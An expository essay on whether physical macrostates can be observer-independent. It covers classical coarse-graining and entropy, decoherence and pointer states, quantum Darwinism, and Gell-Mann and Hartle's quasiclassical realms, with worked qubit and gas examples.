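# Decoherence, quasiclassical domains and quantum Darwinism as a basis for observer-independent macrostates

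## Macrostates, coarse-graining and what "observer-independent" could mean

A macrostate is a group of microscopic states that a physical description treats as one. At each moment, the air in a room has an exact arrangement of molecules, called its microstate. A weather station records only a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and humidity, and an enormous number of microstates give the same readings. A coarse-graining is a rule that sorts all possible microstates into such groups. Boltzmann's entropy, and therefore the usual account of the second law of thermodynamics, presupposes a coarse-graining.

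Almost since statistical mechanics began, physicists have disagreed about whether coarse-graining reflects what people happen to be able to measure and control or is a feature of the physical world that people discover. From the 1970s on, a number of physicists argued that quantum theory goes a long way towards settling this, because interactions between quantum systems wipe out some distinctions and copy others widely. Their arguments are hard to judge without knowing what a coarse-graining does in the simplest case, a classical gas, and what is meant by "observer-independent", which physicists use in at least four senses.

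### A gas in a box

Classical mechanics describes a gas of N particles completely by the position and velocity of each one. These 6N numbers specify a microstate, which is a single point in a 6N-dimensional phase space. A coarse-graining divides this space into regions, each corresponding to a macrostate. Gell-Mann and Hartle's *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy* describes a common method, which divides the gas's container into cells, takes the average energy, momentum and particle number in each cell, and specifies each value only to within some range. Two microstates belong to the same macrostate if all these values fall in the same ranges. The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is S = k log W, where W is the volume of its region of phase space and k is a constant that sets the units. If there are finitely many microstates, W is the number of microstates in the macrostate.

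A toy gas shows how much depends on the choice of cells. Four numbered particles are in a box divided into a row of four quarters. A microstate specifies which quarter each particle occupies, so there are 4⁴ = 256 microstates. Suppose particles 1 and 2 are in the first quarter and particles 3 and 4 are in the second.

Suppose a box holds four distinguishable particles, and a microstate specifies which quarter of the box each particle is in. One observer counts the particles in the left half and finds all four there. Each could be in either of two quarters, so this macrostate contains 2⁴ = 16 microstates, and its entropy (with k = 1) is ln 16 ≈ 2.77. Another observer counts the particles in the two middle quarters and finds two. There are 6 ways to choose which two and 16 ways to place the four particles, so this macrostate contains 96 microstates and has entropy ln 96 ≈ 4.56. Entropy also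 depends on how finely an observer distinguishes the counts. If the first observer can tell only "three or more on the left" from "two or fewer", the macrostate contains 80 microstates and its entropy rises to 4.38.

Now suppose particles 3 and 4 move to the fourth quarter. The left half then holds two particles, so the first bookkeeper's entropy rises from 2.77 to 4.56. The same motion empties the middle, so the second bookkeeper's entropy falls from 4.56 to 2.77.

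Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, uses a large number of balls moving in a box to show that whether entropy rises or falls can depend on which balls we track. The balls that start in the right half begin bunched together and spread out, so if we track only those, entropy rises. In the same motion, the balls that end in the left half begin spread out and end bunched together, so if we track only those, entropy falls. Rovelli conjectures that for nearly every motion of a sufficiently complex system, there is some set of variables whose entropy increases in whichever direction of time one chooses.

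In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) defend Boltzmann's entropy as an objective quantity. They admit that there is freedom in choosing macrostates but think it mostly harmless, arguing that the exact boundaries between regions matter less as N grows. For a dilute gas, the entropy is close to an integral over the density of particles in position and velocity, which does not involve boundaries. This seems right about boundaries, but it does not help with a choice between different variables. If the toy gas has a thousand particles, half in the first quarter and half in the second, the two bookkeepers' entropies differ by about 689, and the gap grows with N.

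The disagreement has little to do with anybody's knowledge, although writers often put it that way. Goldstein and colleagues imagine a sealed room with a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. After ten minutes the room's entropy is either high or low. If someone outside gives each case a probability of one half and computes the entropy of that belief, they get a figure in between, which is wrong in both cases. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, mock the idea that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. Rovelli agrees that a cup of tea cools regardless of what he knows about its molecules. He attributes the coarse-graining to physical coupling rather than ignorance. A box of air that pushes on its surroundings through a single piston has one entropy function, and the same air has a different one if it pushes on two pistons, one with a filter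 that lets oxygen through and the other with a filter that lets nitrogen through.

The choice of variables therefore remains open. Defining macroscopic quantities as the large ones does not settle it. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) gives the objection that even an objective gap between micro and macro scales would not explain why coarse-graining position and momentum is good and coarse-graining energy is bad.

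A further difficulty in classical physics, which Gell-Mann and Hartle stress, is that the exact microstate is always available in principle, so every coarse-graining looks like a convenience. In quantum theory, they find that coarse-graining is "inescapable". Except in trivial cases, the most detailed alternative histories of a closed system interfere with one another, so the theory can assign consistent probabilities only to coarse-grained sets of histories.

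### The quantum terms

Quantum theory replaces phase space with a vector space, called Hilbert space, and the point with a vector. The smallest example is a qubit, a system with two perfectly distinguishable states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, such as an electron whose spin points up or down. Its **state vector** can be any **superposition** α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers and |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement that distinguishes |0⟩ from |1⟩ yields 0 with probability |α|².

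The superpositions |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 each yield 0 half the time when measured as 0 or 1. A measurement of + or − tells them apart with certainty, just as a measurement of 0 or 1 tells |0⟩ from |1⟩. They differ only in the sign between their two parts, which is a special case of relative phase. Effects that depend on the relative phase are called interference.

A projector represents a yes-or-no question. The projector P₀ = |0⟩⟨0| keeps the |0⟩ part of a vector and deletes the rest. For two qubits, the question "do they match?" has the projector |00⟩⟨00| + |11⟩⟨11|, and the vectors for which the answer is definitely yes form a two-dimensional subspace. A quantum macrostate is such a subspace, or equivalently its projector. A quantum coarse-graining is a set of mutually exclusive projectors whose subspaces together span the whole space. Dimension replaces volume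 in the entropy, so the macrostate "they match" has entropy ln 2.

Quantum coarse-grainings can be incompatible in a way that classical ones never are. Any two classical coarse-grainings have a common refinement, which for the two ways of dividing the toy box is the four quarters. A qubit's 0/1 and +/− coarse-grainings have no common refinement, because measuring either one generally disturbs the outcome of measuring the other.

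*A brief introduction to observational entropy* (Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that covers both kinds, S = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Vᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of finding the system in macrostate i and Vᵢ is the size of that macrostate. For a qubit in the state |0⟩, the 0/1 coarse-graining has a certain outcome, so the entropy is 0. The +/− coarse-graining has two equally likely outcomes, so the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. As with the toy gas, the entropy of a single qubit depends on the choice of coarse-graining.

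A **density matrix**, written ρ, can describe a system even when no single state vector can. For a qubit in the state |+⟩, it is a two-by-two matrix with ½ in every entry. For a qubit prepared as |0⟩ or |1⟩ by a coin toss, it has ½ in the two diagonal entries and 0 in the others. A measurement in the |0⟩, |1⟩ basis gives 0 half the time for both qubits. A measurement in the |+⟩, |−⟩ basis always gives + for the first qubit, but only half the time for the second. The off-diagonal entries account for this difference, which is an interference effect.

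Two qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 show **entanglement**, meaning that the pair has a state vector but neither qubit has one of its own. To predict measurements on the first qubit alone, one takes the **partial trace**, which sums over the states of the second. The pair's density matrix contains cross terms between |00⟩ and |11⟩, but these drop out of the sum because the second qubit is in |0⟩ in one part and |1⟩ in the other. This leaves exactly the coin-toss table for the first qubit. In this simple example of decoherence, correlation with the second qubit makes the relative phase undetectable by any measurement on the first alone.

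The **von Neumann entropy** H(ρ) = −Tr(ρ ln ρ) is the Shannon entropy of the density matrix's eigenvalues. It is 0 for |+⟩ and ln 2 for the coin-toss qubit. For the entangled pair it is 0 for the whole and ln 2 for each part, which has no classical counterpart. It cannot serve as an observer-independent thermodynamic entropy, even though its formula contains no coarse-graining, because it is zero for any system with a definite state vector, however hot, and never changes in an isolated system. Von Neumann himself objected to using it for this purpose, in a passage that Šafránek and colleagues quote, because it takes the viewpoint of an observer who can make every measurement possible in principle.

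**Mutual information** measures how much two systems reveal about each other: I(A:B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), where H is entropy. Two qubits set by independent coin tosses have none. If a single coin toss sets both qubits to 0 or both to 1, each of the three entropies is ln 2, and so is the mutual information. *Quantum Darwinism, classical reality, and the randomness of quantum jumps* (Zurek, 2014) compares the classical limit to two books, whose shared content cannot exceed the content of the smaller one. A maximally entangled pair of qubits exceeds this limit, with mutual information of 2 ln 2.

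### Three proposals from quantum theory

H. D. Zeh was the first to argue, around 1970, that a quantum system's environment is crucial to describing it. Few people took notice, partly because he had tied the idea to a "many-minds" reading of quantum mechanics. According to *Decoherence* (2022), Zeh believed the work had nearly destroyed his mainstream career. Interest grew after 1981, when Wojciech Zurek published his first paper on the subject. On their account, interaction with the environment leaves a few states of a system, the pointer states, nearly undisturbed and rapidly decoheres superpositions of them. The environment therefore does some of the sorting of states that people had attributed to whoever describes the system.

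Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle applied the question to the whole universe, which has no environment and had no observers early on. In *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology*, a 1989 conference paper that they put online much later (Gell-Mann and Hartle, 2018), they look for sets of coarse-grained histories that do not interfere and mostly follow classical laws. They called such a set a quasiclassical domain, and later a quasiclassical realm.

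The third proposal, quantum Darwinism, is also Zurek's. People usually learn about an object from light it has scattered, without touching it, and different people can learn the same thing from different parts of that light. Zurek takes this redundancy, the many copies of the same information in separate parts of the environment, as the source of objectivity.

### Four senses of "observer-independent"

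(a) *The definition mentions no observer.* This is the easiest test to pass. The toy gas's division into middle and outer quarters passes it, and so do Rovelli's pistons. It still rules out any account that defines macrostates by somebody's beliefs or acts of looking. Gell-Mann and Hartle count a correlation between two variables of a quasiclassical domain as a measurement situation whether or not anyone is there. Their example is the track that a decaying uranium nucleus leaves in mica deep underground.

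(b) *Many observers can find the value out and agree on it.* In *Environment as a Witness*, Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek define a property as objective when many observers can access it simultaneously, find out what it is without prior knowledge of the system, and reach a consensus about it without prior agreement. Some philosophers of physics would consider this definition too weak. *Observation and Quantum Objectivity* (2012) contains the objection that the account explains how observers come to agree on a property whether or not the system has it. That is a fair description of the definition, and Ollivier and colleagues do call their notion operational. Agreement also doesn't single out one coarse-graining, since observers could agree about what is in the left half of a box and agree just as well about what is in the middle.

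(c) *The physics fixes a unique coarse-graining.* In 1989 Gell-Mann and Hartle hoped that one group of roughly equivalent domains would turn out to be far more classical than all the others, making it the quasiclassical domain, "completely independent of any subjective criterion". They acknowledged that they had not shown this. Shalizi and Moore prove something weaker. Any set of observables can be refined until the present macrostate contains all the information that past observations give about future ones, and there is a unique coarsest refinement that does this. The dynamics determines this refinement for a given starting set, but a different starting set, which depends on the observer, can lead to a different result. They also think that requiring a purely objective macrostate would be too strong, because it would force physicists to use one level of description, while thermodynamics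 and hydrodynamics both work well for the same fluid.

(d) *Any mind would find it worth using.* This is independent of uniqueness, since a unique coarse-graining could be useless, and one with rivals could still be the only one worth using. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different minds will settle on the same concepts, is a claim of this kind. The theory of natural latents, variables that can be read off from any of several separate observations, is an attempt to make it exact. Gell-Mann and Hartle argue from evolution that creatures gather information in order to predict, that only decohering variables allow prediction, and that the histories of a quasiclassical domain are regular enough to make prediction worthwhile. Rovelli grants that the variables of such a domain may be the ones our senses pick up, but replies that they hold enough information for different creatures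 to couple to very different parts of it. In a note, Gell-Mann and Hartle credit the physicist William Unruh with a possible exception, complex adaptive systems that make no use of prediction and function in a highly quantum-mechanical way. If there are such systems, they write, they "are very different from anything we know or understand."

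## Decoherence and pointer states

In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the relative phase is completely hidden from measurements on either qubit alone, but only because the two qubits are perfectly correlated. A photon that scatters off a speck of dust carries away much less information about the speck's position. In practice, decoherence comes from enormous numbers of such interactions, and a model with one system qubit and N environment qubits shows how their effects combine.

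### One qubit and N others

Zurek introduced the model in 1982, and *Decoherence from Spin Environments*, by Cucchietti, Paz and Zurek, solves it exactly. The system qubit starts in a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and each environment qubit starts in its own state. The environment qubits do not affect one another. Each one's state rotates in one direction if the system is in |0⟩ and in the opposite direction if the system is in |1⟩. The interaction never flips the system between |0⟩ and |1⟩.

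After some time, the first environment qubit is in a state |e₁⟩ if the system was in |0⟩ and in |f₁⟩ if the system was in |1⟩, and likewise for the others. Quantum evolution is linear, so a superposition of the two starting points evolves into the superposition of the two results:

a|0⟩|e₁⟩|e₂⟩⋯|e_N⟩ + b|1⟩|f₁⟩|f₂⟩⋯|f_N⟩

The partial trace over the environment gives the density matrix of the system alone. Its diagonal entries stay at |a|² and |b|². The off-diagonal entry starts as ab* (the star marks the complex conjugate), and each environment qubit multiplies it by the overlap of its two possible states:

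ρ₀₁ = ab* × ⟨f₁|e₁⟩ × ⟨f₂|e₂⟩ × ⋯ × ⟨f_N|e_N⟩

An overlap is 1 when the two states are identical and 0 when a measurement could tell them apart with certainty. If every overlap is 0.99, the best possible measurement on one environment qubit would let someone guess the system's value correctly only 57 per cent of the time. Ten such qubits reduce the off-diagonal entry to 90 per cent of its starting value, a hundred reduce it to 37 per cent, and a thousand reduce it to about 0.004 per cent. If the system began in |+⟩, a +/− measurement would have given + every time at first, but after a thousand qubits have interacted with the system it gives + with probability 0.50002.

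The speed of decoherence depends on how strongly the environment qubits interact with the system. If they all start in |+⟩ and have the same strength g, each overlap after time t is cos(gt), and the product closely follows the bell-shaped curve exp(−Ng²t²/2). Cucchietti and colleagues find the same shape for unequal strengths if their variance is finite. An environment qubit that starts in |0⟩ or |1⟩ does not contribute, because it only acquires a phase and its overlap keeps magnitude 1. The overlaps also oscillate, so with equal strengths they all return to magnitude 1 when gt = π, and the interference fully returns. With unequal strengths, the time this takes grows roughly as N factorial. For a macroscopic environment it can exceed the lifetime of the universe, according to Schlosshauer's *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics*.

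The interference therefore survives in the joint state of system and environment, where only a measurement on all of them together could reveal it. Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, contrasts this with ordinary noise such as a fluctuating magnetic field, which also blurs interference when experimenters average over many runs. In any single run the field only rotates the qubit, and a suitable pulse on the qubit alone can reverse the rotation, whereas no operation on the system alone can reverse decoherence. Decoherence also does not require the system to lose energy, and the system qubit here loses none. For a one-gram object at room temperature, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, Zurek estimated that decoherence is about 10⁴⁰ times faster than energy loss.

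### Which states survive

In this model, a system that starts in |0⟩ or |1⟩ stays in that state and never entangles with its environment. If it starts in |+⟩, it ends up with the same density matrix as an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩. The pointer states are therefore |0⟩ and |1⟩, and Zurek calls the process that selects them environment-induced superselection, or einselection.

In general, one finds pointer states from the interaction Hamiltonian H, the part of the energy that involves both system and environment and so governs how each changes the other. A pointer observable O is one that commutes with H, meaning that applying O and then H gives the same result as applying H and then O. The interaction then leaves the value of O unchanged while passing information about it to the environment. In the qubit model, H is the product of an environment operator and the 0/1 observable Z, which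 has the value +1 for |0⟩ and −1 for |1⟩. Z commutes with H, but the +/− observable X does not, because XZ = −ZX.

The classes of a coarse-graining must be mutually exclusive, and Zurek gives a short proof that pointer states are. Suppose an interaction leaves two states of a system, |u⟩ and |v⟩, unchanged and puts the environment into |E_u⟩ or |E_v⟩ accordingly. Quantum evolution preserves inner products, which gives ⟨u|v⟩ = ⟨u|v⟩⟨E_u|E_v⟩. So either ⟨u|v⟩ = 0, or ⟨E_u|E_v⟩ = 1 and the environment contains no trace of the difference between |u⟩ and |v⟩. The two states must therefore be orthogonal if the environment contains even a faint trace of that difference.

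The classes need not be single states. For example, two qubits may interact with an environment that responds only to the number of 1s. The environment distinguishes |00⟩ and |11⟩ from each other and from the other states, but |01⟩ and |10⟩ affect it identically, so every superposition of those two survives. Physicists call the subspace they span a decoherence-free subspace and use such subspaces to protect quantum information. A quantum macrostate is the same kind of subspace. The interaction divides the four-dimensional space into subspaces of dimension one, two and one. This division doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or interests, but it does require someone to specify which parts of the world are the system and which are the environment.

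For larger objects, the pointer observable is usually position. Forces between particles depend on distance, so interaction Hamiltonians typically commute with position, and the states that survive are narrow wave packets. Schlosshauer gives a small-scale example, sugar molecules, which have left-handed and right-handed forms. Their states of definite energy are superpositions of the two forms, but chemists find left-handed or right-handed molecules because collisions with surrounding particles distinguish the shapes. According to *Defining coherent states* (2024), decoherence here depends on a system's openness to its environment rather than on size as such. A sugar molecule decoheres readily, while well-shielded superconducting circuits have shown superpositions of macroscopic electric currents.

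This all assumes that the interaction with the environment dominates. Cucchietti and colleagues also give the system qubit its own energy, which alone would flip |0⟩ to |1⟩ and back. If that energy is small compared with the spread of the environment's influence, the pointer states remain |0⟩ and |1⟩. If it is much larger, the pointer states become |+⟩ and |−⟩, the states of definite energy, even though the environment still responds only to 0 and 1. The flips are then so fast that the environment's influence averages out. Physics still selects the pointer states, but the selection depends on the system's own energy as well as its interaction with the environment.

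The basis that exactly diagonalizes the decohered density matrix need not consist of the pointer states. In the example above, a system that began in |+⟩ and has interacted with a thousand environment qubits has a matrix with diagonal entries of ½ and off-diagonal entries of about 0.00002. However small the off-diagonal entries get, the basis that makes this matrix exactly diagonal is |+⟩ and |−⟩, which are not the pointer states. Schlosshauer discusses this problem for nearly equal probabilities and concludes that stability has to be the criterion.

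### The predictability sieve

Often the system's own dynamics and its interaction with the environment are of similar strength, and no useful observable commutes with both. For these cases Zurek proposed a ranking called the predictability sieve, motivated in *Decoherence and the transition from quantum to classical* by the idea that classical states persist or evolve predictably. One imagines letting every pure state of the system, meaning every state that has a state vector, evolve in contact with the environment, and calculates how mixed each becomes. The measure can be the von Neumann entropy or the purity Tr ρ², which is easier to compute. Purity is 1 for a pure state and ½ for the coin-toss qubit. The pointer states are those that lose the least purity over a range of times.

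The standard example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a mass M on a spring with angular frequency Ω, whose surroundings respond to its position and damp it only weakly. At any instant a pure state loses purity at a rate proportional to its variance in position, Δx². An extremely narrow packet therefore looks best. But Heisenberg's uncertainty principle requires ΔxΔp ≥ ħ/2, so a narrow packet has a wide spread of momentum, and a quarter of a cycle later that has turned into a wide spread of position. Over a whole cycle, the loss is proportional to

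Δx² + Δp²/(M²Ω²).

Under the uncertainty principle, this sum is smallest when Δx² = ħ/2MΩ and Δp² = ħMΩ/2, the solution given in *Environment-Induced Decoherence and the Transition From Quantum to Classical*. States with these spreads are called coherent states. They swing back and forth without changing shape and are the closest quantum counterpart of a point in classical phase space. For a one-gram mass that swings once a second, Δx is about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

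Which states are most predictable depends somewhat on the timescale. A packet half as wide as the coherent state loses purity about twice as fast over a full cycle, but more slowly over times much shorter than a cycle, an effect that *Predictability sieve, pointer states, and the classicality of quantum trajectories* notes for states squeezed in position. The optimum is also broad, and Zurek's review, *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical*, describes the best states as a "mesa". Zurek thinks it unlikely that sieves based on entropy and on purity could differ much, but he would like a better mathematical treatment of the differences.

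Neighbouring coherent states overlap, so they are not mutually exclusive and, by Zurek's proof, cannot be perfectly stable. To coarse-grain them into macrostates, one has to group them into cells of phase space, and the predictability sieve does not determine the boundaries between cells.

### A dust grain in deep space

Even nearly empty space contains an environment, because it is filled with the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. *Apparent wave function collapse caused by scattering* gives the flux of this radiation as about 10¹³ photons per square centimetre per second. A dust grain one millimetre across has a cross-section of slightly less than 0.01 square centimetres, so it scatters roughly 10¹¹ of these photons every second.

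Each photon acts as one environment qubit. Its wavelength is about two millimetres, and if the grain is in a superposition of two places much closer together than that, the photon scatters in almost the same way from either, so its overlap is very near 1. In this regime the off-diagonal term shrinks as exp(−ΛΔx²t), where Δx is the distance between the two places and Λ depends on the flux and on how strongly the object scatters. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the rate. The rate levels off once the distance exceeds the wavelength, because a single photon then distinguishes the two places completely.

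According to Schlosshauer, the cosmic background radiation alone takes about one second to decohere a grain a hundredth of a millimetre across that is in a superposition of two places one grain's width apart. For a large molecule a thousand times smaller, also displaced by its own width, it takes 10²⁴ seconds, over a million times the age of the universe. *Spacetime Quantum Mechanics and the Quantum Mechanics of Spacetime* cites a calculation by Erich Joos and H. D. Zeh that the same radiation decoheres a grain in two places a millimetre apart in about a nanosecond. The hundredfold greater distance alone speeds up decoherence ten-thousandfold, and a larger grain would account for the rest of the difference. If that grain was also a millimetre across, about a hundred photons struck it in the nanosecond.

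Some published decoherence times should not be taken literally. Schlosshauer's figure for the smaller grain in ordinary air, 10⁻³¹ seconds, comes from the formula for long wavelengths. Air molecules have wavelengths far shorter than the grain, so the decoherence rate should level off at the collision rate, about 10¹⁸ per second. That makes the time nearer 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, which is still far too short for anyone to see the grain in two places. Schlosshauer reports excellent agreement between theory and experiment where the collisions can be controlled, as with fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) passing through a thin background gas.

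### Why it takes three

The environment also removes an ambiguity in what it means for one system to have measured another. The state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 equals (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2, because |++⟩ is ½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩) and |−−⟩ is ½(|00⟩ − |01⟩ − |10⟩ + |11⟩), so the |01⟩ and |10⟩ terms cancel in the sum.

If the second qubit is a measuring device, then in the first form it seems to have measured whether the first qubit is 0 or 1, and in the second, whether it is + or −. These observables are incompatible, and nothing in the state favours either. Schlosshauer shows the same ambiguity for a pair of spins, where the choice extends to every direction in space. The ambiguity arises when the amplitudes have equal size. If they differ, only one way of writing the state pairs orthogonal states of one system with orthogonal states of the other.

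Adding an environment qubit that matches the other two gives (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2. Written in terms of + and −, this becomes

½(|+++⟩ + |+−−⟩ + |−+−⟩ + |−−+⟩).

When the first qubit is +, the device may be + or −, so the device alone carries no information about whether the qubit is + or −. The device's states match the qubit's one-to-one only for 0 and 1. Andrew Elby and Jeffrey Bub named the general result the triorthogonal uniqueness theorem. If a state of three systems is a sum of terms that each give every system a state, and each system's states in different terms are orthogonal, then no other sum of this kind equals the same state, apart from changes in order and phase. This holds even when the amplitudes are equal.

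The theorem does not guarantee that a state of three systems has a triorthogonal form, and many have none. The commutation condition explains why particular interactions produce this form. According to *Instability, Isolation, and the Tridecompositional Uniqueness Theorem*, the unique form can also differ wildly between two very close wavefunctions, which matters because real states are never exactly triorthogonal. One must also choose the three systems before applying the theorem, as *Uniqueness of a convex sum of products of projectors* makes explicit.

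### What decoherence leaves open

Decoherence does not explain why a measurement has one outcome. Joos, one of the founders of the theory, writes in a passage that Schlosshauer quotes, "Does decoherence solve the measurement problem? Clearly not." The decohered qubit has the same density matrix as the coin-toss qubit, but the coin-toss qubit is in one of the two states, and a person who looked at the coin would know which. The decohered qubit is entangled with its environment, and their joint state still contains both alternatives.

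Interpretations of quantum mechanics fill this gap in different ways. Collapse theories change the equations so that only one alternative survives, while Everett's relative-state interpretation keeps them all and makes each outcome relative to an observer's records. Schlosshauer argues that it is enough to explain why observers perceive definite outcomes, since we know of definiteness only from experience. The gap matters less for defining macrostates, because a coarse-graining is a set of alternatives, and decoherence can determine that set without determining which alternative occurs.

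A second, mathematical gap is that decoherence, in its usual form, cannot explain the Born rule without circularity. The partial trace is justified because it predicts measurement statistics correctly, and those statistics come from the Born rule, which says that the probability of an outcome is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Some results about pointer states avoid this problem because they follow from the evolution alone, including that |0⟩ never entangles with the environment and that states leaving different imprints on the environment must be orthogonal. But calling an off-diagonal factor of 0.00004 negligible, or ranking states by purity, already assumes that small amplitudes mean small probabilities.

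Zurek's reply is to derive the Born rule from a symmetry of entangled states that he calls envariance, short for entanglement-assisted invariance. Take the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 of a system and a distant environment. Swapping 0 and 1 in the system gives (|10⟩ + |01⟩)/√2. This swap acts only on the system, so the environment's probabilities stay the same. Since the system's 1 now goes with the environment's 0, the system's two probabilities must have changed places. A second swap, on the environment alone, restores the original state without changing the system's probabilities. The system's probabilities are therefore the same after changing places as they were before, so each is ½.

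Unequal amplitudes reduce to this case. If the amplitudes of 0 and 1 are √(2/3) and √(1/3), we can split the measuring device's record of 0 into two equal parts. This leaves three terms of equal amplitude, two of which contain 0, so the probability of 0 is 2/3. In the later review *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, Zurek (2022) calls the derivation "manifestly noncircular", and it does avoid the partial trace.

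The argument still relies on the assumptions that the outcomes have probabilities, that perfectly matched outcomes are equally probable, and that an operation on a distant system does not change local probabilities. Zurek defends the last by arguing that violating it would allow faster-than-light signals, but this is itself a claim about what measurements can show. The first assumption is the hardest to do without. If both alternatives persist in the joint state, as Zurek holds, it is not obvious what the probability of one of them refers to. The symmetry does not settle this, because it shows only that the two probabilities are equal if they exist.

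## Quasiclassical realms and their entropy

Pointer states are defined for a system that someone has already separated from its environment. The universe as a whole has no environment, so Gell-Mann and Hartle assign probabilities to events in it using decoherent (or consistent) histories, a formulation of quantum mechanics that Robert Griffiths began in 1984 and Roland Omnès also developed.

### Histories and their interference

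A history is a sequence of answers to questions at successive times, for example that the Earth's centre of mass is in one region at noon and in another at one o'clock. The possible answers at each time form a quantum coarse-graining. To represent a history α, one takes the initial state |Ψ⟩, lets it evolve to the first time, applies the projector P₁ for the first answer, lets the result evolve to the second time, applies P₂, and so on:

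C_α = Pₙ U ⋯ P₂ U P₁ U

Each U is the evolution over one interval, and the operators act from right to left. C_α is the history's class operator, and |Ψ_α⟩ = C_α|Ψ⟩ is its branch vector. The branch vectors of all the histories add up to the full evolved state. The obvious candidate for a history's probability is the squared length of its branch vector.

Squared lengths do not always behave like probabilities. In the two-slit experiment, an electron passes through a barrier with two slits and lands on a screen. If the waves from the left and right slits reach a point with amplitudes ψ_L and ψ_R, the electron lands there with probability |ψ_L + ψ_R|². But the histories "left slit, then here" and "right slit, then here" have squared lengths |ψ_L|² and |ψ_R|². At the centre of a bright fringe, where the amplitudes are equal, the probability is twice the sum of these squared lengths. At the centre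 of a dark fringe, the probability is zero even though the sum is positive.

A single qubit behaves in the same way. Let |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the slits, and + and − for a bright and a dark place on the screen. The qubit starts in |+⟩ and does not evolve between questions. The histories "0, then +" and "1, then +" both have the branch vector ½|+⟩, so their squared lengths add up to ½, although a qubit in |+⟩ gives + with certainty. Now let a second qubit record the slit, so that the pair starts in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The branch vectors become ½|+⟩|0⟩ and ½|+⟩|1⟩, which are orthogonal. Their squared lengths still add up to ½, which is now the correct probability of +.

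The inner product of two branch vectors therefore measures how much the histories interfere. Gell-Mann and Hartle call it the decoherence functional, D(α,β) = ⟨Ψ_β|Ψ_α⟩, or Tr(C_α ρ C_β†) if the initial state is a density matrix ρ. A set of histories satisfies medium decoherence if D(α,β) ≈ 0 for every pair of different histories. The diagonal entries D(α,α) are then the probabilities of the histories, and the set counts as a realm.

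Probabilities add up correctly as long as the real part of D vanishes, but Gell-Mann and Hartle require more because of an argument by Lajos Diósi. For two isolated systems, the joint D is the product of the separate ones, and the product of two imaginary numbers is real. Two sets of histories could therefore satisfy the weaker condition separately but violate it together.

Medium decoherence is also fragile, because extending the histories with later alternatives can destroy it. In the example with one recorder, if the histories also specify whether the recorder is later + or −, both branch vectors for + become |+⟩|+⟩/(2√2), and they interfere again. Gell-Mann and Hartle (2013), in *Adaptive Coarse Graining, Environment, Strong Decoherence, and Quasiclassical Realms*, rule this out with a condition they call strong decoherence, which requires different pasts to be correlated with orthogonal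 states of the variables that the histories do not follow. Those states serve as records, and the past alternatives remain decoherent as long as the set keeps meeting the condition when it is extended into the future.

The unfollowed variables need not be specified in advance. If the projectors at one time commute and each has an infinite-dimensional subspace, the whole space factors into a part on which the projectors act and a remainder, which is the environment at that moment. This division may change from one moment to the next. A finite-dimensional space may have no such division. For example, the two-qubit subspaces with zero, one and two 1s have dimensions one, two and one, which have no common factor greater than one, so no environment can be factored out. Gell-Mann and Hartle conclude that a system-environment split is a consequence of coarse-graining and not a postulate of the theory.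 That seems right, but it replaces the choice of an environment with a choice of projectors.

### Why histories cannot be perfectly detailed

Gell-Mann and Hartle proved that quantum theory, unlike classical mechanics, requires coarse-graining. A completely fine-grained set of histories specifies, at every available time, which vector of some orthonormal basis the system is in. The last projector then has the form |i⟩⟨i|, so the branch vectors of all histories ending in outcome i are multiples of |i⟩. Decoherence requires these branch vectors to be orthogonal, but two multiples of the same vector are orthogonal only if one of them is zero. A completely fine-grained set can therefore decohere only if each final outcome has exactly one possible past.

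Sets like this exist, but nothing happens in them. In one example, every question is whether the system is still in the state into which |Ψ⟩ must have evolved. The dimension of the Hilbert space also limits how many histories can have nonzero, mutually orthogonal branch vectors. For ten qubits the limit is 1,024, while a complete set of questions at each of five times gives about 10¹⁵ histories. The same limit applies to coarse-grained histories, which is one reason Gell-Mann and Hartle would stop subdividing any branch whose probability is already negligible.

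The proof shows that some detail must be left out, but not which detail. In the qubit example, leaving out the recorder is enough. A great many sets of histories decohere, including incompatible sets with no common refinement, and quantum mechanics alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. Gell-Mann and Hartle single out the familiar set by its variables and the laws those variables obey. Whether it has serious rivals is a separate dispute.

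### Variables that hardly change

The variables are the cell averages of energy, momentum and particle number that also serve for a classical gas, taken here in a large box of matter with short-range forces. The energy variable for a cell of volume V, for instance, is

ε_V = (1/V) ∫ ε(x) d³x,

where the integral runs over the cell. These are also the variables of the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes the flow of fluids. A history states, at each of a series of times, the range in which each average lies. The set is a quasiclassical realm if it decoheres and its likely histories follow closed deterministic equations, apart from frequent small fluctuations and occasional large branchings such as measurements.

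The reason for choosing these variables is clearest when one cell fills the whole box. The total energy never changes, so its projectors commute with the evolution. Specifying it at ten different times is equivalent to specifying it once, and its histories decohere exactly. The energy in a smaller cell changes only through flow across its walls. Doubling the cell's side gives it eight times the energy and four times the wall area, so for the same flow per unit area its energy changes at half the relative rate. Large cells are therefore close to the exactly conserved case, and decoherence should fail only gradually as they shrink.

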